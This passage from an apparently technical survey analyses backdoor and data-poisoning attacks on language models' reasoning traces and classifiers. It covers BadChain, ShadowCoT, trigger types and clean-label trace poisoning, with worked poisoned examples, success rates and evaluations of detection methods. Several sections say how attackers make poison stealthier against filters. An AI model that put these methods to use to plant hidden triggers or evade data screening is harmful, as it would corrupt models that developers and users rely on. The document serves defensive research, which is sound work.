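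Two later attacks start from text that the attacker did not write. *DecepChain* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a model attempt problems, keeps the wrong attempts, and adds a trigger to their questions. Fine-tuning on these samples produced a low success rate on most datasets, but reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers after the trigger then raised it above 95% in most cases. *MirageBackdoor* (Zeng and colleagues) leaves the trace correct and changes only the answer. At a 5% poisoning rate, its average success rate was between 84% and 96%, depending on the model. It also relies on reinforcement learning, and on extra training text that is placed after the answer and that users never see. Both attacks require control over training that someone who only uploads a dataset does not have.

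### Four poisoned versions of the salt problem

The table applies each pattern to the salt problem, whose correct answer is 16%.

| Pattern | Question | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadChain | rare phrase added | correct up to 0.16, then multiplied by 2.1 | 33.6% |
| ShadowCoT | ordinary phrase added | step 2 finds 65 g of salt instead of 60 g | 17% |
| DecepChain | trigger added | the model's own mistake: it averages 10% and 20% | 15% |
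| MirageBackdoor | trigger added | correct throughout | whatever the attacker chose |

If the defender has an answer key, checking the answers catches all four. Every poisoned sample has a wrong answer, while a clean sample has one with probability e, the teacher's error rate. For complete samples, therefore,

TV(P, Q) ≥ 1 − e

If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the distance is at least 0.9, however well the attacker writes the trace. For DecepChain, this is nearly all of the difference apart from the trigger. Its poisoned traces are ordinary outputs taken only from the wrong attempts, so Q(x) = P(x)/e for every wrong trace and 0 for every correct one. Because the likelihood ratio is the same for all wrong traces, nothing else in the trace helps to separate a planted mistake from an ordinary one after the answer has been checked.

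Suppose 10 of 1,000 samples are poisoned with wrong answers, and the teacher's error rate on the rest is 10%. Deleting every sample with a wrong answer removes all 10 poisoned samples, along with about 99 clean ones. Counting the wrong answers does not reliably reveal that the dataset is poisoned, because 109 is only about one standard error above the 100 expected in a clean dataset.

Many datasets have no answer key, or their makers don't check answers against it. A careful reader could still reject 33.6%, since a mixture cannot be stronger than its strongest ingredient. The ShadowCoT version would pass the sanity check in step 6 of the original trace, because 17% lies between 10% and 20% and is closer to 20%. Comparing its answer with its trace doesn't help either, because the answer follows from the trace. That comparison should help with MirageBackdoor, where the answer and the trace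 contradict each other. When Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5 make the comparison, it flagged 80% of MirageBackdoor's outputs on a common-sense benchmark but only 6% on GSM8K. The 6% probably reflects a weak checking procedure, since a program could compare the last number in an arithmetic trace with the answer.

### Counting strings

Counting repeated phrases would expose the BadChain version. A rare phrase that occurs in 10 of 1,000 questions and never in the reference data will be near the top of any list of unusual phrases, so the defender needn't know it in advance. The number 2.1 is unremarkable by itself, but it is very hard to find an innocent explanation for an extra multiplication by 2.1 after the calculation is finished in ten unrelated problems.

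The ordinary phrase in the ShadowCoT version is harder to find, because honest questions contain it too and no wrong step recurs. But questions containing the phrase still get wrong answers more often. If the phrase occurs in 30 questions, 10 of them poisoned, and 10% of clean answers are wrong, then about 12 of the 30 answers will be wrong instead of 3. An excess this large would occur by chance about once in 65,000 times, and a dataset of 1,000 questions contains far fewer than 65,000 phrases that occur 30 times. This test again needs an answer key, and it fails if the trigger is a style or a sentence structure, because there is then no string to count.

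### Scoring perplexity

Whether perplexity reveals an inserted step depends mainly on the trace's length. Suppose a language model's average surprise is 1 unit per token on ordinary text (perplexity is e raised to this average) and 4 units on a strange step of 20 tokens. The step raises perplexity by about 49% in a trace of 150 tokens, but by only 1.2% in one of 5,000, which is too little to distinguish from normal variation. The defender could score short passages instead, but a long trace has hundreds of them, and some clean passage will be just as surprising. The false 65 g is even harder to detect, because only one number is wrong and the later steps follow from it.

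The published measurements are hard to reconcile. Zhao and colleagues report an average perplexity of 24.7 for ShadowCoT and 41.9 for BadChain, but give no value for clean traces. On GSM8K, Zeng and colleagues report 23.7 for a clean Qwen2.5-1.5B model and 58.3 for the same model with BadChain. But BadChain almost never succeeded on this model in their main experiment, so successful inserted steps are very unlikely to explain the higher value. Park and colleagues tested ONION, a detector that removes tokens one at a time and measures how perplexity changes. On GSM8K, the probability that it scored a BadChain output as more suspicious than a clean one was between 0.36 and 0.58, depending on the model and the trigger, where 0.5 is guessing.

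Their own test, STAR, did much better, with values between 0.94 and 1.00 on the same comparison. For each token rₜ of the trace, it computes

sₜ = log p(rₜ | prompt, earlier tokens) − log p(rₜ | earlier tokens)

and raises an alarm if high values persist. A multiplication by 2.1 is improbable in general but probable after a poisoned prompt, so the difference is large. Park and colleagues suggest that STAR would also work on backdoors planted in training, but they did not test this. It would probably not work for screening a dataset with a clean model. Such a model has not learned what the trigger means, so the trigger would not make the strange step any more probable.

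All these measurements are of text that a model wrote under attack, not of the poisoned training traces, which could be more or less conspicuous than the outputs they lead to.

### How far these traces are in-distribution

BadChain's traces are fluent, but they are in-distribution in few other ways. Shen and colleagues found that people trusted them over 25% less than DecepChain's traces, and LLM judges over 30% less. ShadowCoT's traces can more plausibly be called in-distribution, because they resemble what models write when they make mistakes, and some of them are actual model mistakes. Zhao and colleagues ran three detectors on ShadowCoT's outputs and found that they flagged 11.7% on average. They give no false positive rate, so the detectors could have done slightly better than chance or no better at all.

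DecepChain comes closest to matching clean traces because its traces are the model's own. But a plausible mistake can become obvious when the inspector has the relevant evidence. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *OPBackdoor* that DecepChain's invented reasoning in a translation task was conspicuous to LLM inspectors.

In all of these attacks, the complete backdoored samples differ greatly from clean ones. Chaudhari and colleagues make the same criticism of ShadowCoT and similar attacks, arguing that the close link between trigger, flawed reasoning and wrong answer gives a defender several signs to look for. Both they and Foerster and colleagues use clean-label trace poisoning, which removes the wrong answer, the most exposed of these signs.

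## Triggers made of sentence structure, style or topic

Counting repeated phrases works only if the trigger is a phrase. An attacker can instead use a syntactic template, which is the outline of a sentence's grammar, such as a subordinate clause followed by a main clause. A writing style can also serve as a trigger, and so can a topic or meaning, which makes a semantic trigger. For the salt problem, the three might look like this:

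- **Structure:** "If a technician mixes 200 g of a 10% salt solution with 300 g of a 20% salt solution, what is the concentration of the mixture?"
- **Style:** "The candidate is hereby requested to determine the concentration obtained by combining 200 g of a 10% salt solution with 300 g of a 20% salt solution."
- **Topic:** the original question, unchanged. Any question about salt solutions sets off the backdoor.

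Researchers use the terms "syntactic" and "semantic" inconsistently. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) calls a trigger "syntactic" if it consists of particular tokens, while *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also applies "semantic" to structure and style. *Lethe* (2025) separates meaning from structure, as this report does.

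### The first experiments, on text classifiers

The best-known experiments, from 2021, used text classifiers, small models that give a sentence one of a few labels and write no reasoning. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked classifiers for film reviews, offensive language and news topics. They used a paraphrasing model to rewrite some training sentences so that each began with a subordinate clause, and gave all the rewritten sentences the same label. "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", with the label "positive". They poisoned 20% of the training data, or 30% if the model would later be trained further on clean data. The attack success rate was 91.5% to 99.9%, and accuracy on clean sentences fell by at most 2.3 points.

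In *Mind the Style of Text!* (2021), Qi, Chen and colleagues rewrote sentences in the style of the Bible and achieved attack success rates between 90.2% and 98.0%. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022) describes a similar attack.

Some of this success may be spurious. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) suggests that changing a sentence's style can also change its true label. If rewriting makes a negative review sound positive, a clean model would also classify it as positive, and the experiment would count that as a successful attack.

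### Deleting surprising words

Both teams tested their attacks against ONION, a defence from Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*. It looks for words that don't fit their sentence. The language model GPT-2 first computes the perplexity p₀ of the whole sentence, then the perplexity pᵢ of the sentence without its i-th word. The suspicion score of that word is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

A high score means the sentence reads much more naturally without the word. In "I really love cf this 3D movie", "cf" would get a high score. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold before the sentence reaches the classifier. The defender uses clean validation data to set the threshold as low as possible without hurting accuracy. ONION cut the success rates of attacks that insert words or sentences by 56 points on average and lowered accuracy by about one point.

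ONION cut the average success rate of the syntactic trigger by less than 1.2 points and that of the style trigger by 0.8. It can only remove single words, and no single word carries these triggers. Deleting "If" from the salt problem, for example, would leave the rest ungrammatical, so perplexity would probably rise and "If" would get a negative score.

Scoring whole sentences by perplexity does no better. In *Hidden Killer*, the poisoned sentences had an average perplexity of 187, against 224 for clean ones. This is weaker evidence of stealth than it seems, because the scores came from GPT-2, which the attackers had already used to discard paraphrases with very high perplexity.

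Rewriting the test sentences works somewhat better. Translating them into Chinese and back left attack success rates of 84 to 92% on film reviews, and putting them into a very common sentence structure lowered the rates to 57 to 69%. Both methods also reduced the attacked models' accuracy by 6 to 12 points, so Qi, Li and colleagues consider them impractical.

### Hard for people, easy for a classifier

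*Hidden Killer* calls its trigger invisible, and it nearly is to human readers. Annotators read 40 poisoned and 160 clean film-review sentences and tried to identify the ones a machine had altered. The published scores imply that they found about 2 of the 40. In the same test of the Bible style, they found 4 of 40 and wrongly flagged 9 of the 160 clean sentences.

A trained classifier did far better. On an equal mix of paraphrases and originals, it told them apart with 96.6% accuracy, so the total variation distance between the two is at least about 0.93. For the Bible style, the accuracy was 94.7%, so the distance is at least 0.89.

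These classifiers had labelled examples of the poison, which a defender lacks, but the syntactic trigger would have been easy to find without them. The attackers deliberately chose a rare template, found in only about one of the 6,920 film-review sentences (0.01%). Poisoning 20% of the data would raise that to nearly 1,400 sentences, and anyone who parsed the data and counted templates would notice.

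An attacker can avoid this by choosing a common template, though the attack then succeeds somewhat less often. The success rate was 88.9% with a template that 32% of clean sentences already had, compared with 96.9% with the rarest. It is odd that a common template works at all, because so many clean sentences with the same structure had the other label. The model may have learned to recognise the paraphraser's style instead of the template. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) cites an attack in which paraphrasing by a particular model is itself the trigger.

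Style involves a similar trade-off. Qi, Chen and colleagues picked the style of the Bible because it was the easiest of five styles for a classifier to recognise. The style of English tweets was the hardest, at 78.4% accuracy, and its attack success rate was only 72.3%. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) also argues that distinctive styles may work better but are easier to spot as outliers, and predicts that attackers will look for a compromise.

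### Chat models

The *Hidden Killer* template is still a standard test case, for example in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026). Researchers have also tested structure and style triggers on models that write whole replies. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues planted backdoors in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The trigger was a direct question beginning with a word such as "how" or "why" in some runs, and Shakespearean style in others. They mixed 200 poisoned samples with 20,000 clean ones, a much lower share than in 2021. The triggers made the models comply with harmful requests, with high success rates before the defence was applied. The question template made up 0.02% of the film reviews in *Hidden Killer*, but it is an ordinary way to ask a chatbot something, so counting templates might not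 reveal the trigger.

Poisoned data alone does not always teach a model to respond to a style trigger. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite prompts in six styles, then trained four chat models to add a sentence promoting a website whenever a prompt had the chosen style. The Bible style succeeded on 92% of test prompts with Mistral and 51% with Llama 3.1. On Llama 3.1, the other five styles succeeded at most 11% of the time, compared with 98.5% for a single rare word. An additional training objective raised those five styles to between 63% and 94%, but an attacker who only uploads a dataset cannot add one. The training set had 500 samples, 20% of them poisoned, so more poisoned samples might have worked without the additional objective. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) also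 describes structure and style as less effective triggers than words.

Wei and colleagues describe their style triggers as hard to detect. ONION flagged about 80% of the prompts with an inserted word and none of those in Bible style. But the backdoored model can itself be used to distinguish Bible-style prompts from ordinary ones. Mistral showed the planted behaviour on 91.5% of Bible-style prompts and 0.5% of ordinary ones, so the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions must be at least about 0.91.

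In another style, prompts rewritten as step-by-step instructions had an average perplexity of 10.75, against 19.12 for clean prompts. Wei and colleagues count the lower perplexity as a sign of stealth, but a filter that also flags unusually low values could catch some of these prompts.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, report that comparing a sample's perplexity with that of clean data detects many syntactic and stylistic triggers. With Llama 3.1 and a 10% poisoning rate, this filter flagged 63 to 96% of samples with a syntactic trigger on three datasets, along with 4 to 44% of clean samples. For the Bible style on one dataset, it flagged 82% of poisoned samples and 97% of clean ones, worse than guessing. The share of clean samples flagged on that dataset ranged from 10% to 99% depending on the attack. Clean questions are the same for every attack, so the scores probably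 also reflected the models' replies. If so, the filter may often have detected the planted output, a fixed computer command, rather than the trigger.

Attackers continue to look for subtler styles, and *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) uses the emotional tone of a prompt.

All these experiments used labels or ordinary chat replies, not reasoning traces. The findings about detecting odd questions should also apply to trace datasets, since they contain similar questions. It is less certain whether a student would learn a style trigger as readily from long traces.

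### Ordinary questions with the wrong kind of trace

When the trigger is a topic, every question in the poisoned dataset can be genuine. Das and colleagues study Virtual Prompt Injection, an attack in which a teacher model writes slanted responses to ordinary questions about a topic, such as a politician. The poisoned dataset pairs the original questions with these responses. In more than 1,000 evaluations, they found that topic triggers were generally better than token triggers at making a model negative about a subject, but neither kind worked well for making the model positive. They assume an attacker who controls the whole training process and can use far more poisoned data than someone who tampers with a public dataset.

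A defender who reads only the questions in such a dataset will find nothing, because nothing is wrong with them. Only the link between the topic and the responses is abnormal. To make this precise, let p(q) be the probability of a question q in clean data, and p(r | q) the probability of a trace r given that question. Let p′ stand for the same quantities in the poisoned dataset. The questions are marginally indistinguishable if p′(q) matches p(q), which means that they look clean when considered on their own. The traces are conditionally indistinguishable if p′(r | q) matches p(r | q) for practically every question. An attacker who alters only traces achieves the first automatically, but not the second. The distance between the complete datasets is then the average of the distances for each question:

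TV(p, p′) = Σ_q p(q) · TV(p(r | q), p′(r | q))

Suppose that a dataset has 10,000 questions, 100 of them about salt solutions, and that 30% of clean traces on any topic omit the final check (step 6 of the salt trace). The attacker wants the student to skip this check whenever the topic is salt solutions, so they remove it from every salt trace that has one. The questions are unchanged, and traces without a check are common. In the whole dataset, the number of traces without a check rises from about 3,000 to 3,070, an increase of only 1.5 standard errors. Among the salt traces, it rises from about 30 to 100, an increase of 15 standard errors, so a defender who compares traces topic by topic would almost certainly notice it.

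The same idea works against the 2021 attacks, because the poisoned sentences all have the same label even when the syntactic trigger is a common template. One such template appears in 32% of clean film reviews. At a 20% poisoning rate, about 72% of the sentences with that structure would be labelled positive, instead of roughly half.

### What each check needs

| Trigger | Check | Reference data |
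|---|---|---|
| Structure | count sentence templates in the questions | clean questions of the same kind |
| Style | score or classify the style of each question | clean questions of the same kind, plus examples of the suspected style to train a classifier |
| Topic with too many questions | count questions per topic | the mix of topics the dataset should have |
| Topic with a normal share of questions | compare traces within each topic | clean traces on that topic from the same teacher |

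The first check works better when the template is rare in clean data. Suppose an attacker adds 200 poisoned questions to 20,000 clean ones. If the template normally makes up 0.01% of questions, the defender finds about 202 instances instead of 2. If it normally makes up 32%, the defender finds only about 136 more instances than expected, or 0.7% of the dataset. Two clean collections of questions could easily differ by that much.

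Counting topics helps only if the attacker adds new questions. Even then, an unusual mix of topics is weak evidence of a backdoor, because many clean datasets concentrate on a few subjects.

Comparing traces within topics is the most informative test, but the defender doesn't know which topic or which feature of the traces to examine. Testing 100 features in each of 1,000 topics takes 100,000 comparisons, so to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, the defender should ignore any deviation below about 4.9 standard errors. The deviation in the salt example is 15 standard errors, but an attacker who poisons fewer than about 32 of the 100 salt traces would stay below the threshold. Poisoning so few may weaken the attack, because the remaining clean traces train the student to keep the check. With about 32 poisoned traces, a student that exactly reproduced the frequencies in its training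 data would skip the check about half the time, compared with 30% without any poison.

A rare topic suits the attacker better. If the dataset has only 10 questions about salt solutions, the attacker can poison all of them, leaving no clean traces on the topic to counteract the poisoned ones. The chance that 10 clean traces would all omit the check is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. But if all 100,000 comparisons were like this one, an average of 0.6 would show a pattern this extreme by chance, so the defender could not tell it from a coincidence.

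## Right question, right answer, altered reasoning

Clean-label trace poisoning alters only the reasoning in a sample and leaves the question and the correct final answer unchanged. The name comes from image classification. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues used correctly labeled training images to make a classifier mislabel one chosen picture in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). Tsipras, Turner and Mądry used such images to plant a backdoor with a trigger in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019).

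An answer key can't detect these samples, because their answers are correct. But this also makes the attack harder, since every poisoned sample teaches the student model a right answer. In image classification, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label backdoors need more poisoned samples than other backdoors and still succeed less often. The two main studies on reasoning traces got different results on how much harder the attack is. Foerster and colleagues poisoned up to 17% of the training data and changed few of the student's answers, while Chaudhari and colleagues poisoned 1% and changed most of the targeted answers in three of their five experiments.

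### Changing the problem halfway through

In the attack by Foerster and colleagues, a poisoned trace starts on the question asked, soon switches to a different problem that is supposedly equivalent, and solves that one instead. The final answer is still the correct one for the original question. For the salt problem, the trace might find the first 20 g of salt, then switch to the average age of two school classes, supposedly because it is easier, and work that out at length. The sample would still give the answer as 16%.

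Their main set has four problems. Each asks for the last three digits of a product, either of the first x whole numbers (x factorial) or of the first x Fibonacci, Lucas or Mersenne numbers. Some poisoned traces switch from factorials to Fibonacci numbers, some from Fibonacci to Lucas numbers, and the rest from Lucas to Mersenne numbers. No trace contains more than one switch, but the student was meant to combine them, so that a question about factorials would lead to Mersenne numbers. Because the problem itself is the trigger, the test questions used 25 different wordings.

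Foerster and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mix of these traces and the 1,000 clean ones in s1K, a public dataset. They asked it 400 questions, 100 on each problem, with values of x not used in training. They counted a trace as diverted only if it ended on a different problem from the one asked, and an answer as diverted only if it addressed a different problem.

| Poisoned traces per switch | Share of training data | Diverted traces | Diverted answers |
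|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 5.7% | 10.25% | 3.25% |
| 40 | 10.7% | 30.75% | 4.5% |
| 70 | 17.4% | 63.75% | 14% |

The 63.75% figure understates how well the switches worked, because a quarter of the questions were about Mersenne numbers, and no poisoned trace leads away from those. Without them, the rate is 85%. But the student hardly ever chained the switches together. In the largest setting, only 3 of the 100 traces on factorials got as far as Lucas numbers, and none reached Mersenne numbers. The attack therefore planted three separate one-step backdoors, but the more ambitious plan to hide a long detour in harmless fragments mostly failed.

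The rates were lower on two sets of programming problems. With 70 poisoned traces per switch, the attack diverted 41% and 36% of traces, and 9% and 8% of answers. Foerster and colleagues suspect that the sentences claiming equivalence were too wordy in these sets. The poisoning did little harm to ordinary performance. Compared with the same model trained on clean traces, the poisoned model scored slightly higher on two benchmarks and 10 points lower on the 2024 AIME (three questions out of thirty).

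### Why most answers stayed correct

Foerster and colleagues give two reasons why so few answers followed the traces. One is self-correction, where the student returns to the original problem while still reasoning. They found that the student openly discussed the mismatch in only 17 of 680 traces, and in one of these it went back and forth before settling on the wrong problem. More often, it didn't mention the switch. Self-correction lowers the share of diverted traces, but it can't explain the gap between 63.75% and 14%, because a trace that returned to the original problem doesn't count as diverted.

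The gap must come from their other reason, that the visible trace does not determine the answer. A student would work on Fibonacci numbers until the end of its trace, then begin the answer by restating the factorial problem and solve it from scratch. The training data encourage this because each poisoned sample pairs reasoning about the wrong problem with the right answer to the original one. The training loss is lowest for a student that gives that answer a high probability despite the reasoning before it, so the student learns to rely on the question and ignore the altered reasoning.

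Another run supports this explanation. Foerster and colleagues changed the answers in the poisoned samples for the last switch to match the diverted reasoning. On test questions for that switch, 84% of the student's answers were then diverted too. The rate stayed at about 14% for the other two switches, whose training answers were still correct. So the student can carry a diversion into its answer if the training answers also follow the diversion, but such samples are no longer clean-label.

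The markers that separate a trace from its answer may also play a part. Some outputs contained several of these markers by mistake, and the student often changed problems at each one. In the main runs, each poisoned trace had a short random string where the new problem began, and the student learned to write this string before it switched. Without the string, the rates in the largest setting fell from 63.75% to 50% for traces and from 14% to 12.25% for answers. When the string also appeared at the start of the training answers, the rate for answers was 19.25%. Foerster and colleagues conclude that the student treats such strings as signals to change its reasoning, which is plausible but based on only a handful of runs.

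Other researchers have found that traces and answers can be only loosely connected in models without a planted backdoor. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, fine-tuned a small model on school word problems damaged in three ways. Wrong traces with right answers hurt its accuracy the least, and right traces with wrong answers hurt it the most. Valmeekam and Palod (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models from scratch on traces unrelated to the problems they were paired with, and these models did about as well as models trained on correct traces. In question answering, *Position* (2025) reports better results from incorrect traces than from correct ones, as long as the final answers were right.

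The content of a trace still matters, however. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a model that lost only 4.3 points of accuracy when 70% of the digits in its training traces were corrupt, but fell to 2.7% accuracy when all of them were. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) finds that clean traces substantially improve accuracy on problems unlike those in training, and that a correct answer is weaker evidence of a valid trace as problems get longer. Invalid traces accompanied 0.5% of the correct answers at one problem size and 31.6% at a size about 50% larger. An attacker who wants to change answers through traces alone can therefore expect some influence but cannot count on it.

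### How well a judge found the detours

Foerster and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as an LLM judge to flag samples with inconsistent reasoning. It flagged 98.6% of the poisoned samples in the number-sequence set, and 63.8% and 66.8% in the two programming sets. It also flagged 43.9% of the clean samples from s1K. They take this as evidence that filtering is impractical.

That conclusion is too pessimistic for the number sequences. The gap between the two rates puts the total variation distance at 0.55 or more, which a defender could use. Deleting every flagged sample would remove 439 of the 1,000 clean traces but leave only about 3 of the 210 poisoned ones. That is a large loss of good data, but it would have stopped this attack, since even 30 poisoned traces had no effect. For the programming sets, the gap is only 20 and 23 points. The same filter would leave 70 to 76 poisoned traces, or about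 25 per switch, and in the first set that many were enough to divert some traces. All these gaps may be partly due to subject matter, since the clean samples covered different problems.

A simpler check, comparing the last result in each trace with the final answer, would have found many of the number-sequence samples. It can miss switches between x factorial and the product of the first x Fibonacci numbers, because both end in 000 from x = 15 onwards and the trace can reach the correct answer by coincidence. In a switch between the Fibonacci and Lucas products, the last digits always differ from x = 5 onwards, because the Fibonacci product is then divisible by 5 and no Lucas number is. In a switch between the Lucas and Mersenne products, they differ from x = 3 onwards, because the Lucas product is then even and the Mersenne product is always odd. The check would therefore flag nearly all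 the poisoned samples of these two kinds.

The dataset as a whole also looks odd because Foerster and colleagues added new samples instead of altering existing ones. In the largest setting, 210 of the 1,210 questions ask for the last three digits of a product. Each question is harmless, but so many together are easy to notice. The string of random characters would also top any list of unusual strings. The version without it is stealthier and, based on the figures above, only somewhat less effective.

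### Adding something to a correct solution

*Thought-Transfer*, by Chaudhari and colleagues, appeared four months later and shares four researchers with the earlier study. Its poisoned traces still solve the problem in the question, but the attacker adds a passage on another topic, either as a separate block after the original reasoning or merged into it by a language model. In the salt problem, the trace would go through all six steps and reach 16%, but along the way it might compare careful measurement with careful protection of one's data and recommend a particular privacy service.

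The attacker wants the planted behaviour to appear on target questions that occur nowhere in the training data, such as a request for a good textbook or for advice on safe browsing. Chaudhari and colleagues used a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. In four experiments, they altered 10 of the 1,000 traces in s1K, all on organic chemistry. In the fifth, they altered 200 of 20,000 programming traces, covering many tasks but not web scraping (collecting data from web pages). The table gives the results for merged traces.

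| Planted behaviour | Subject of the altered traces | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| recommends an invented chemistry textbook | organic chemistry | 79% |
| recommends NordVPN for online privacy | organic chemistry | 69% |
| teaches that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic | organic chemistry | 43% |
| teaches that a VPN gives complete anonymity | organic chemistry | 22% |
| imports a wrong library name in web-scraping code | mixed programming tasks | 98% |

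Aromatic molecules are unusually stable rings, and many are not benzene-like, so the third behaviour is a chemistry error. The fourth is also an error, because websites can still recognise a VPN user by cookies or browser settings. In the last experiment, the student's code referred to "bs5" instead of "bs4", a widely used library. If an attacker published malicious software under the name "bs5", anyone who ran the code could install it.

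Each rate comes from 100 test questions, and the two rates for chemistry targets are averages over three training runs. Related subjects clearly helped with false concepts (43% for chemistry and 22% for privacy). For product recommendations, the 10-point gap is close to what chance could produce with so few questions. The appended version did as well as the merged one at promoting the textbook (78.7%) but worse at planting the false idea about aromaticity (34.3%).

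The untrained model never showed any of these behaviours, and the poisoned models never recommended the textbook in replies on unrelated subjects such as physics and mathematics. Neither comparison covers ordinary chemistry problems, where the book's title appeared in the training data. A user who read the student's traces on such problems might see the title.

The behaviour was also hard to remove. Training a poisoned model for three more epochs on an equal amount of clean data lowered the success rate only from 81% to 80%. Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse solutions, lowered the rate on a smaller model from 60% to 51%, but also lowered the model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 63.8% to 51.2%. Longer reasoning did not change the recommendations. The false concept appeared less often as the limit on reasoning rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but became more frequent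 again at 4,096 and above.

Chaudhari and colleagues measure their benchmark gains against the Qwen model before any reasoning training. In the NordVPN experiment, for example, the model's score rose from 78.0% to 88.2% on MATH-500 and from 39.4% to 51.0% on GPQA. When they varied the share of poisoned traces, the scores stayed roughly the same, so the poison neither caused nor reduced the gain. Training on the dataset lowered the scores of models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

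### The two filters

Besides using an LLM judge, Chaudhari and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on the same 100 poisoned and 100 clean traces. The filter did worse than random deletion, discarding 18% of the clean traces at a cut-off that caught 15% of the poisoned ones. The difference of three traces could be chance, but there is no sign that the poisoned traces had higher perplexity. This is to be expected, since a language model wrote the added passages.

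The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged 41% of appended traces, 18% of merged traces and 14% of clean ones. Merged traces were easier to detect when the added passage was about online privacy than when it was about chemistry textbooks, presumably because a remark about VPNs is out of place in a chemistry problem. An attacker can therefore make merged traces harder to detect by choosing a target related to the subject of the problem.

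These results are good evidence that a general search for surprising or incoherent text misses most of this poison. They are weaker evidence about detection in general, because neither defence compares traces with each other. A judge that sees one trace at a time will find a title no more suspicious if it appears in ten traces than if it appears in one.

### Why the second attack reached the answers

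The less successful attack used far more poison, so the amount of poison doesn't explain the difference. The models and training methods also differed, so the two studies can't be compared exactly. But a difference in their samples probably matters a great deal. Foerster and colleagues put the target questions into the training data with correct answers. In the largest setting, the student saw 70 examples of a question about factorials answered correctly. Chaudhari and colleagues left the target questions out, so the student never saw a request for textbooks answered without mention of the invented one.

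The planted behaviours also differ in how much they conflict with what the model already knows. A student that can calculate factorials has to suppress that ability to give the answer to another problem, but it doesn't have to suppress anything to add one more book to a list of recommendations. Chaudhari and colleagues give the same explanation for their lower rates with false concepts, which compete with correct information from the model's original training. Their test is also easier to pass, because naming the product in an otherwise good reply is enough, whereas Foerster and colleagues require the answer to be about a different problem.

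It is unclear why the student recommends the invented textbook, since the final answers in the samples by Chaudhari and colleagues are also clean and could have taught it to mention the textbook only in the trace. Perhaps the answer to a chemistry problem gives no reason to mention a textbook, while a reply to someone who wants reading suggestions naturally takes them from the trace. One could test this guess by adding a few samples in which a user asks for textbooks, the trace mentions the invented one, and the answer leaves it out. If the guess is right, the success rate should drop.

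A third experiment fits this account, although its purpose is defensive. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) tests a way for the owner of a teacher model to prove that somebody trained a student on its outputs without permission. The owner rewrites 10% of the traces to include an arbitrary association between a trigger and a target phrase, but keeps the answers correct. A student trained on these traces learns the association, which is effectively a backdoor. With five test questions, the owner could identify two of three student models at least 98% of the time and the third 55% of the time. With 20 questions, the rate was at least 99% for all three, and the false alarm rate was at most 2%. Altered traces should be able to plant this sort of behaviour because an arbitrary association contradicts nothing the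 student knows.

### What a defender could count

Neither attack produced traces statistically indistinguishable from clean ones. A defender who has never heard of the invented textbook could still find its title by looking for phrases much more common in the dataset than elsewhere.

This works better with more reference data. Suppose the title appears in 10 of the 1,000 suspect traces and in none of 1,000 clean ones. If a phrase were equally common in both sources, all ten occurrences would fall on the suspect side about once in 1,024 cases. Long traces contain many thousands of phrases, so a search for this pattern would also turn up many coincidences. With 114,000 reference traces, the size of OpenThoughts-114k, the probability falls to about 1 in 4 × 10²⁰, so coincidence is no longer a problem.

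The list would still contain innocent entries, such as names of chemical reactions, because the two datasets cover different subjects, so somebody would have to review it. But a book title or brand that appears in ten chemistry traces and in none of their questions would be strange, and checking that the book does not exist takes about a minute. The wrong library name is even easier to catch, because a program can extract every library name from 20,000 code samples and look each one up in the public package index, without any reference traces.

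An even easier method works in this case. Chaudhari and colleagues altered a public dataset, so anyone who has the original can compare the two files and find the ten traces that differ. An attacker can prevent this comparison by generating a new dataset.

The false concepts are much harder to count. Ten traces can express the wrong idea about aromaticity in ten ways. One might call a nitrogen-containing ring non-aromatic, and another might define aromatic compounds as those built on benzene. Clean traces on organic chemistry often use the same words, so no word or phrase has to become noticeably more common. The distance between poisoned and clean traces may still be close to 1, because a chemist who knew what to look for could sort them almost perfectly. A defender who didn't know what to look for would have to reduce every trace to the claims it makes, group claims that mean the same thing,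 and compare how often each group occurs.

Foerster and colleagues tried something similar. They had DeepSeek-R1 group its own complaints about 210 poisoned and 210 clean samples. The largest group held 42 generic complaints about wrong calculations or conclusions. Groups of 35, 25 and 20 complaints concerned particular kinds of subsequence, and these came from the poison. Foerster and colleagues argue that nobody could have picked out these groups without knowing the attack. That seems right for someone with only one list. A second list, from clean data on a similar range of subjects, would probably have shown the difference, because three of the larger groups concern one narrow topic.

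Finding a repeated pattern is also easier than removing it without knowing what it is. Ma and colleagues tested their watermark against a copier who paraphrases every trace and one who deletes the text around every equals sign. The watermark survived both, paraphrasing strengthened it, and the student models became worse at mathematics. They did not test counting which associations recur, which should easily reveal one that appears in a tenth of all traces.

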